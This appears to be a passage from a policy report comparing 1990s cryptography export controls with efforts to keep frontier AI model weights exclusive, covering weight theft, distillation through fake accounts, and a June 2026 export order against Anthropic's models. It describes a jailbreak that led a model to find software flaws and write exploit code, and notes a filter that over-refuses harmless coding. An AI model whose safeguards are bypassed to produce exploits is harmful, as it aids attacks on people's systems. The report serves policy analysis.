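An expiring licence can stop a smuggled chip from working, but nobody can recall a file that outsiders have copied. The United States tried to keep copyable information from foreigners when it restricted exports of strong *cryptography*, the mathematics of scrambling messages so that only someone with the right key can read them, from the 1970s until 2000. The controls kept encryption weak in ordinary products for most of the 1990s, but they did not stop determined people abroad from getting strong encryption. Model weights held under a monopoly could leak in similar ways.

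### The NSA loses its lead

Until the mid-1970s, most Americans who understood modern cryptography worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own. Universities hardly taught the subject. When the government wanted a standard cipher for banks and other businesses, it chose a design from IBM, and the NSA persuaded IBM to shorten the key. The resulting Data Encryption Standard (DES) of 1977 had a 56-bit key.

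The NSA lost its near-monopoly because outsiders worked out the mathematics for themselves. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. In 1977 three researchers at MIT followed with a cipher built on the same idea. British government cryptographers had discovered both methods a few years earlier and kept them secret until 1997. They lost their lead within those few years even though nobody had stolen the methods.

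In 1977, an NSA employee warned a professional society of engineers that publishing cryptography research might break arms export laws. Researchers published anyway. In 1978, the government put secrecy orders on two patent applications for encryption devices but withdrew them after protests. The NSA then settled for asking researchers to submit their papers for voluntary review before publication.

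### Short keys for foreign customers

The government had more success with companies. It classed encryption products as munitions, so exporting one required a licence from the State Department. Under a 1992 compromise, software companies could get quick approval for products with 40-bit keys. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, offered a version with 128-bit keys to Americans and one with 40-bit keys to everyone else.

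An attacker can break a cipher by trying every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tested about 90 billion DES keys a second. At that speed, an attacker could try all the keys in these times:

| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds |
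| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²⁰ years |

The machine found a DES key in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possible keys. Three years earlier, a French researcher had needed eight days and about 120 office computers to break a message that Netscape's browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key. As computers became faster, keys within the legal length limit gave foreign customers less protection each year.

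### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the Clinton administration tried to allow strong encryption while keeping the government able to decrypt it. The NSA had designed the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Each chip would also have its own second key, split between two government agencies, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves to listen in. Some proposals for AI would similarly split a model's weights among several governments.

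The US government could not make people buy the chip, and stronger products without a government key were already available. Buyers therefore had little reason to choose a telephone whose calls the government could decrypt, and foreign buyers had no reason to. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the strong encryption while bypassing the part that gave investigators access. The Justice Department was the only large customer, and the scheme had failed by 1996.

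### PGP and the Bernstein case

In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Other people put it on the internet, and users abroad soon had it. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years over a possible breach of the export rules, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

The US export rules covered a program on a disk but not the same code on paper. MIT Press published the source code of PGP, an encryption program, as a book in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

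Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The government told him he would have to register as an arms dealer and get an export licence first, so he sued. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment. In 1999 an appeal court panel held, two to one, that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on publication. The full court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before it did.

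The Bernstein case left no binding appellate ruling. A law against publishing model weights would probably face a similar challenge, and the outcome is hard to predict. Bernstein's argument was helped by the fact that programmers read and discuss source code, but nobody can read model weights, which can consist of a trillion numbers.

### What the export controls delayed

In January 2000 the US government let companies export mass-market encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review. People could also publish free encryption source code online if they notified the government. American software companies had lobbied for this because they were losing sales to foreign competitors. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries.

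The export controls probably delayed strong encryption most for people who never thought about encryption. Large companies obeyed the rules because they had too much business to lose, and some sold the weak version to everyone to avoid maintaining two products. Most foreign users used whatever encryption came with their browser. The NSA therefore presumably read more of their messages, but the records that would show how many more are secret.

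Anyone abroad who wanted strong encryption badly enough could download PGP or buy a foreign product. US export controls also could not stop foreign experts from catching up, and in 2000 the US government chose a Belgian design to replace DES.

The delay also did lasting harm to the security of Americans. In 2015, fifteen years after the United States dropped the policy, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-strength keys, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

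### How outsiders could get a frontier model

A monopolist of weights would have to worry about four routes by which outsiders could get the same capabilities.

| Route | What outsiders get | The monopolist's main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | The whole model | Guarding the file |
| Distillation | Part of the model's ability | Limiting who can send it requests |
| Open release by another developer | A whole model, usually a weaker one | None after publication |
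| Independent reinvention | The method, then a model of their own | Limiting their access to chips |

### Five levels of security against theft

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, set out the five security levels that people in the field now use as a yardstick. Each level should stop attackers of roughly a given size. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, the report describes 38 ways of attacking a laboratory and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one.

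| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

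A monopoly meant to keep frontier models from rival governments would need level 5, because those governments would make stealing the weights a top priority. There was no detailed standard for that level until May, when Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They aim only for security that could "plausibly thwart" such an attack.

The laboratories appear to fall well short of this. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at about level 3 in 2026, which means they could probably stop criminals but not a determined state. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used access given to a contractor to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release. Using a model is different from having its weights, but the incident suggests that a laboratory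 can lose control through a supplier even when its own systems are secure.

The companies' stated plans also stop short of level 5. According to AI Lab Watch, which tracks the laboratories' safety commitments, Google DeepMind's framework lists levels 2 to 4, depending on how capable the model is, and the company describes these as recommendations only. Anthropic says its security protects its weights against most attackers, but does not claim it would stop the most capable states.

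The size of the file gives defenders some help. A thief with full use of a 10-gigabit connection could send out a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes. Suppose the data centre normally sends out 50 gigabytes of text a day, and its owner caps all outgoing traffic at 100 gigabytes (these two figures are invented). The thief then has only 50 gigabytes a day to use:

1,000 ÷ 50 = 20 days

That gives the guards almost three weeks to notice. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing traffic for this reason. A cap doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a drive, and a thief could shorten the transfer by compressing the file, with some loss of quality.

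### Known leaks and thefts

Two of the clearest leaks of model weights came through outsiders whom the developers had trusted with the files, rather than through spies. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral leaked through an employee of one of its early customers. A monopolist selling only hosted access would never give outsiders the weights.

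In the best-known criminal case, the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A jury convicted him in January 2026. The files he took described Google's chips and data-centre software rather than model weights, and would have helped a rival train its own models.

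Google's security researchers said in September 2026 that hackers were increasingly targeting AI models and source code, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. It is hard to know how often they succeed, because a government that had stolen a frontier model would keep quiet, and the laboratory might not know about the theft or might not want to disclose it. Wiblin, who thinks China may already be stealing weights, suggests on the 80,000 Hours podcast that Congress could require companies to fix their security before they train more powerful models.

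### Distillation: the accusations

Distillation leaves more evidence than theft, because the developer can see the requests. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek that month in a letter to a congressional committee.

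The numbers then grew quickly. In June, Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had collected 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 fake accounts since April, according to Tom's Hardware. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total at over 151 million between May and July. It also attributed over 23 million to Moonshot in the same months, and over 12 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. It says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and kept the answers as training data.

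Anthropic bases these claims on network addresses, account records and the timing of the requests. It says some of Moonshot's account data matched the public profiles of senior staff, and that MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. These details make the attributions more believable, but the underlying records are private. Anthropic also sells Claude and lobbies for the chip controls, which it argues distillation helps Chinese companies get around.

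The US government has backed the companies. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax, of systematically copying American models since late 2024, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies have sources that companies lack, but it is unclear how much of their case rests on what the American laboratories told them.

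### The replies from China

Moonshot denied that distillation explained its Kimi K3 model's gains and credited design changes, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington called the American complaints a deliberate attack on China's AI industry, and had dismissed an earlier White House memo as "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

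Chinese officials were less dismissive in private. According to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, they told American officials in July that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete promises.

They have a point about distillation, which is not in itself illegal and which developers everywhere use to make cheaper versions of their own large models. Computer Weekly notes that American laboratories are also accused of training their models on other people's work without permission. But that does not excuse using fake accounts and stolen payment cards, if Anthropic's description is accurate.

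### How much can distillation copy?

The volumes sound enormous but are small next to the data that goes into a frontier model. Suppose each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write:

151 million × 2,000 = 302 billion tokens

Alibaba said it trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, so the copied text would equal less than 1% of that. The copied text would have cost about $7.5 million at Claude Opus 4.6's list price of $25 per million output tokens.

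Small amounts of good data can still improve a model significantly. Developers build a model's basic abilities in *pretraining*, which takes most of the data and computing power, then refine particular skills in *post-training*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation would mainly affect post-training, and therefore the smaller updates between major releases. Anthropic says it got significant gains in coding and reasoning in its own experiments, using fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

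American officials disagree about how valuable the copying is. The September advisory calls distillation the "critical core" of the accused companies' model development. According to Axios, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that distilled models' abilities might not last as developers get better at blocking distillation. The evidence does not settle this. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* points out that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation and how much from its engineers.

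### Why blocking accounts is not enough

A company caught distilling has little to lose, since F in the diversion inequality is only the cost of replacing some fake accounts. Anthropic says that when it banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in Fortune that current export controls don't cover large-scale distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened to put offenders on the Entity List, which would require suppliers to get a licence before selling them American technology. Being listed would raise F considerably for a company that still depends on American chips.

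A developer can also sell to fewer people. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the public. The US government went further in June 2026, when it ordered restrictions on access to Anthropic's models. A monopolist could vet every customer, but refusing customers would give them another reason to look for a different supplier.

The defences may have started to work. In November, Reuters reported that new safeguards against distillation, along with the chip controls, were delaying Chinese models (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Zhipu, whose GLM-5.5 was due that month, was one of the companies running late. These reports rely on unnamed sources and can't separate the effects of the safeguards from those of the chip shortage.

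### Free models a few months behind

Some outsiders do not need to steal or distil a closed model. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. A customer refused a frontier model that month could therefore have downloaded a similar one for free by the autumn.

Four months is an average across many tests, and the gap may be wider in real use because developers can tune models for well-known tests. Epoch AI's estimate also predates Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. Transformer judged that K3 still trailed the American frontier, but it was close enough to alarm officials in Washington.

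An American monopoly could forbid American companies to publish their weights, but not Chinese companies such as Moonshot. It could only try to slow Chinese developers by limiting their access to chips, or try to persuade Beijing to restrict publication too. Beijing might agree, since anyone can also use an open-weight model against China.

### Reinvention becomes cheaper every year

Methods are even harder to guard than weights. A later RAND report explains that a developer can keep its weights in a few secure places, but its methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and employees' memories. Engineers who change jobs take much of this knowledge with them, even if they copy no files.

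In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and kept the training method secret. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later and published its method. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of copying from its models, so DeepSeek may not have reinvented the method entirely on its own. But other developers could now use the published method without learning OpenAI's.

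Better methods also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the requirement for language models halves about every eight months, which makes training almost three times as efficient each year. Their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a yearly gain of between 1.8 and 5.3 times, so a sixfold gain would be slightly above the top of it. If the yearly gain is g, the compute needed after t years is:

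C = C₀ ÷ gᵗ

For a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, the requirement in two years would be:

- At a threefold yearly gain: 10²⁶ ÷ 9 = 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations
- At a sixfold yearly gain: 10²⁶ ÷ 36 = 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations

A data centre may rent roughly 750 H100s to Chinese companies without an American licence. Those chips would need more than ten years to complete the original training run. Two years from now, they could train an equally capable model in about 14 months at the threefold rate, or three and a half months at the sixfold rate. To keep the limit as strict as it is today, officials would have to lower it to about 83 chips in the first case and 21 in the second, which is fewer than many universities and ordinary companies own.

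Efficiency gains also help the monopolist, which could use the same methods on its much larger stock of chips and stay ahead. But they make it much harder to keep any particular capability exclusive for long. If a model becomes dangerous once it can do a certain thing, such as help design a biological weapon, a two-year lead only delays others from building a model that can do it too.

Small developers may catch up more slowly than the formula suggests. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found in 2025 that much of the past gain came from methods that help most at large scale.

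### Where the comparison with cryptography breaks down

PGP ran on any personal computer, so anyone who had the program could use it. A one-terabyte model, by contrast, needs at least 13 H100s to fit in memory, and in practice probably two servers with eight chips each. At $30,000 a chip, those 16 chips would cost about $480,000. A criminal group or a small state could afford this and run the model for a few users at a time. Serving millions of customers, or running huge numbers of AI researchers at once, would take many thousands of times more hardware.

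Chip controls can limit what a rival state gains from stolen weights or published methods, whereas the cryptography controls had no similarly scarce hardware to restrict. DeepSeek publishes its research and has skilled engineers, but its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000, according to leaked comments published in Transformer. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs close to the performance of leading Western developers.

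Weights also go out of date faster than ciphers. People still use strong ciphers from the 1990s, but a stolen frontier model may be little better than a free one within months. A rival that relies on theft to stay at the frontier has to keep stealing, which gives defenders more chances to catch it. Obsolescence offers less protection against a thief who wants a model for a single attack, because an old copy would still work.

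## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models

A developer that sells only hosted access can cut off all its customers at once. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. This was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The government lifted the order 18 days later.

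### A voluntary framework, 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of companies and institutions an early version of Mythos, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access by early June.

President Trump responded to the new hacking risks on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told officials to build a classified test of hacking ability, which the director of the NSA would use to decide which models were "covered frontier models". He also gave them 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, let the government examine it for up to 30 days before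 other trusted partners received it, and help choose those partners.

One section of the order stated that nothing in it authorised a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This only prevented officials from using that section as authority for licensing. Another clause preserved agencies' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports.

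### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model. Fable has strong filters and was open to the public, while Mythos has fewer filters and went only to vetted organisations for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government about this. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

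David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, says officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable, and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence before giving Fable or Mythos to a "foreign person" anywhere, and it faced criminal and civil penalties for violations, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Both models were offline worldwide by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

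Checking the nationality of people who log in would not have been enough. Many companies build Anthropic's models into their own software, which may send requests automatically on behalf of a foreign employee. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship, so a second, similar order might affect fewer Americans.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Sacks said the one Amazon found made a "cyber weapon" operable. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the case for caution. If officials believed that foreigners could unlock dangerous hacking abilities, it was safer to stop access first and settle the technical argument later. This is reasonable when a few days' delay might let someone attack a hospital or a bank.

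Anthropic began disputing the evidence on the first evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases. It did not claim that Fable is immune to jailbreaks, and said that probably no developer can make an immune model yet.

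Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's later tests, three less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable. All eight models Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic also says that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

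Anthropic ran these tests itself, but the government could easily have repeated them because the other models were available. If the results are right, Amazon's finding alone was a weak reason to withdraw Fable. Officials may have feared that the same method would unlock something worse. They were also concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). Lutnick's letter did not explain which of these concerns mattered.

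The missing explanation also made it harder to rule out a political motive. Earlier that year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. This doesn't prove retaliation, but a published standard would have let outsiders check whether officials were treating Anthropic the same as its rivals.

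Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked for such a standard in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They wanted to know whether other models had the same capability, what would persuade the department to lift the order, and who would decide.

### Approved partners, then everyone

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions named in an annex to a second letter. Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could use it too. A French engineer in California might therefore lose access by changing jobs. Fable had stronger safeguards but stayed off for longer, presumably because anyone could sign up for it.

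Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. He said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models, as Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) reports. Anthropic's own list is more specific:

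- It will give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- It will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

The first promise probably matters most, because it gives officials a role in releases long after the order ended. Anthropic's published version gives them time to test a model but no right to veto its release. They may not need a veto while they can still restrict a model by sending another letter.

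Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases, though it refuses harmless coding requests more often. It is hard to tell whether the filter, the promises or the daily talks persuaded Lutnick.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since proposed a scale for judging jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak lets a user do that existing tools don't, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort those attacks require, and how easily other people can find the method. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things. Such a scale would have given both sides specific criteria to argue about in June, but the companies drafting it have an interest in setting a high threshold for government action.

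### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 without an order

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners instead of to the public. The company said it did this at the government's request and had told officials which partners were taking part. Wingrove and Metz report that the government also approved the partners.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". The distinction is a good one, because safety testing checks whether a model is fit for release, while picking the customers also determines which companies get it before their competitors.

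The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The request had delayed the public launch by about two weeks, although no legal order is known to have required the delay. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two products in one evening.

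### Is using a model an export?

Export rules cover information as well as goods. If an American company shows a controlled chip design to a Canadian engineer in Texas, the law treats this as an export to Canada, even though nothing has crossed a border. Lawyers call this a *deemed export*. The rule applies only when someone "releases" controlled technology or source code to a person who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

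Fable's customers send questions and get answers without ever seeing the model's weights or source code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security advised companies that using software remotely was not an export if they transferred no technology or source code, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The vote suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

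Rozenshtein, a law professor, separates three things that the government might have been trying to control.

| Controlled item | Foreigners affected | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anthropic employees who handle the files, and anyone who receives a copy | Fairly strong, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous answers | Users who obtain them | Arguable, if an answer is "information necessary" to build or use a controlled item |
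| Any use of the model | All users | Weak, because earlier official advice points the other way |

The order covered any use of the model. The department might argue that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The essay also doubts the argument about dangerous answers, because Lutnick restricted the models themselves without identifying any such answers or the controlled items they might help build.

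Lutnick relied on two powers. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets the department demand a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department can use the second power through an "is informed" letter, which binds one company without a public rule. It has sent such letters about chip exports to China fairly often. This one required a licence for a Canadian lawyer as well as for a Chinese intelligence officer, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls its breadth unprecedented.

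On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The company dropped the case after the government restored access, according to a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). The court therefore never decided whether answering a foreigner's question is an export.

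### The category for weights that nobody enforced

The AI Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of closed models under their own export category, 4E091. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Some accounts of the Fable episode wrongly describe the rule as rescinded that month, but the category stayed in the regulations until November 2026. The rule that removed it states that the Biden-era controls had "never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

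Enforcing 4E091 would not have stopped ordinary foreigners from using Fable, because Anthropic never sent them the weights. It could have barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from accessing the model, including some of those needed to fix the jailbreak.

Mayer Brown suggests that the Bureau could instead place models above certain technical thresholds in a temporary export category and publish those thresholds. Developers would then know before a launch whether they needed a licence. This would replace a private letter to one company with a rule for all developers, though it would not settle whether hosted access counts as an export.

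### Could Congress require a licence for weights?

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that a licensing law for AI models would probably survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. They expect courts to protect the algorithms that researchers write, but not the weights. The Bernstein case on encryption would be of limited help to a challenger, because the appeal judges treated source code as speech but did not extend this to object code, which weights resemble more closely. But Mark and Scher also expect courts to protect text that people write with a model's help, so a customer could still argue that shutting down a hosted model restricts their speech.

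A court that saw the licence as a restraint on speech would look closely at the procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and go promptly to court to defend a refusal. The Court is less strict about permits that do not depend on what someone wants to say, but even these need standards clear enough for a judge to review the decision. The June letter had no time limit and no stated standard, and, like other export decisions, it was exempt from most ordinary court review.

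The president might also lack the power to create a licensing system alone. Under the *major questions doctrine*, courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency claims authority over something of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that model licensing would need a new law. They also advise Congress to specify what developers are entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Anthropic had already launched Fable when the order arrived, so it would probably have had a stronger claim to a hearing than a developer still waiting for permission.

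Mark and Scher think courts would uphold a ban on publishing AI research only if the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. So an American monopolist could probably stop companies from releasing weights more easily than it could stop researchers from publishing the methods for making them.

### Voluntary rules or licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government now has a de facto licensing system, in which officials decide what standards a new model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may use it. It imagines a president secretly approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but argues that people outside the government could not easily find out if it did.

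The secrecy of the test adds to the pressure on developers. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) points out that a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by approaching the government. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but still had not published it by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two pieces are not independent.

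"De facto licensing" is a fair description of that summer, when the two companies could not offer their newest models freely until officials agreed. But the government's legal power was narrower than it would be under a true licensing system, because an export order does not forbid sales to Americans. Americans lost Fable only because Anthropic could not distinguish them from other users, and a developer that checks nationality reliably could keep serving them.

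Anthropic and its critics in Washington both accept that the government may need to block some AI models. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the government should have the power to block models that outside testers found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic repeated on 12 June that it supported such a power under a transparent process set by statute. The Center for American Progress also accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, and that the June order may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts, and perhaps to give itself the power to override such restrictions.

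### What the shutdown showed about control

The order cut off foreign users faster than any chip control has. R Street argues that export controls need physical chokepoints, where officials can track goods by serial number. That is a good reason to doubt whether Anthropic could identify every foreign user, but its servers were a chokepoint, and the company cut off all the customers using them in under seven hours. The government could not have cut off access this way to an open-weight model, or to one that Moonshot ran in China.

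The speed was also a problem for countries that depend on American models. European officials complained to Washington about their new dependence on its decisions, according to Semafor. They had no part in the June order and could not appeal it. A government that wants to sell hosted access to its allies would have to persuade them that it won't cut them off again at 90 minutes' notice.

Anthropic also did not challenge the order in court, although it was already suing over the supply-chain label. It had confidentially filed for a stock market listing, and a long lawsuit could have frightened investors. HSF Kramer suggests that cooperation may get companies faster results than litigation. That is probably sound advice for a company losing sales every day, but without a lawsuit, no court reviews the officials' legal claims.

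### Bills since June

In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and give the government statutory power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That power would remove much of the doubt about whether the government may stop a release. The government's decisions would be easier to challenge only if Congress also required published criteria and allowed a real appeal.

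In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring reports support in both parties for mandatory safety frameworks, but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the form of Congress's effort was still unclear on 1 December. The November export rule covers access to chips but not foreigners' use of American models, so it does not fill the legislative gap.

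## Proposals for a single US government project

In June 2026 the US government decided who could use two of Anthropic's models, but Anthropic still owned them. A more drastic proposal would put all frontier AI development in the United States into one government project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites this call as a reason to plan for such a project, without saying whether it would be a good idea.

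The Manhattan Project had no private competitors, but a single government AI project today would have to buy, take over or shut down several very valuable companies.

### Purchase, legislation or emergency powers

Buying the laboratories would raise the fewest legal problems, but Congress would have to approve the money and the owners could refuse to sell. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are also parts of much larger companies, which would have to split them off.

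Congress could instead take ownership by law, as it did with nuclear material in 1946, and compensate the owners. Bostrom (2025) mentions a cheaper method in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*: ban unlicensed frontier projects and issue only one licence. The excluded companies would probably sue, arguing that the ban had taken their business without compensation.

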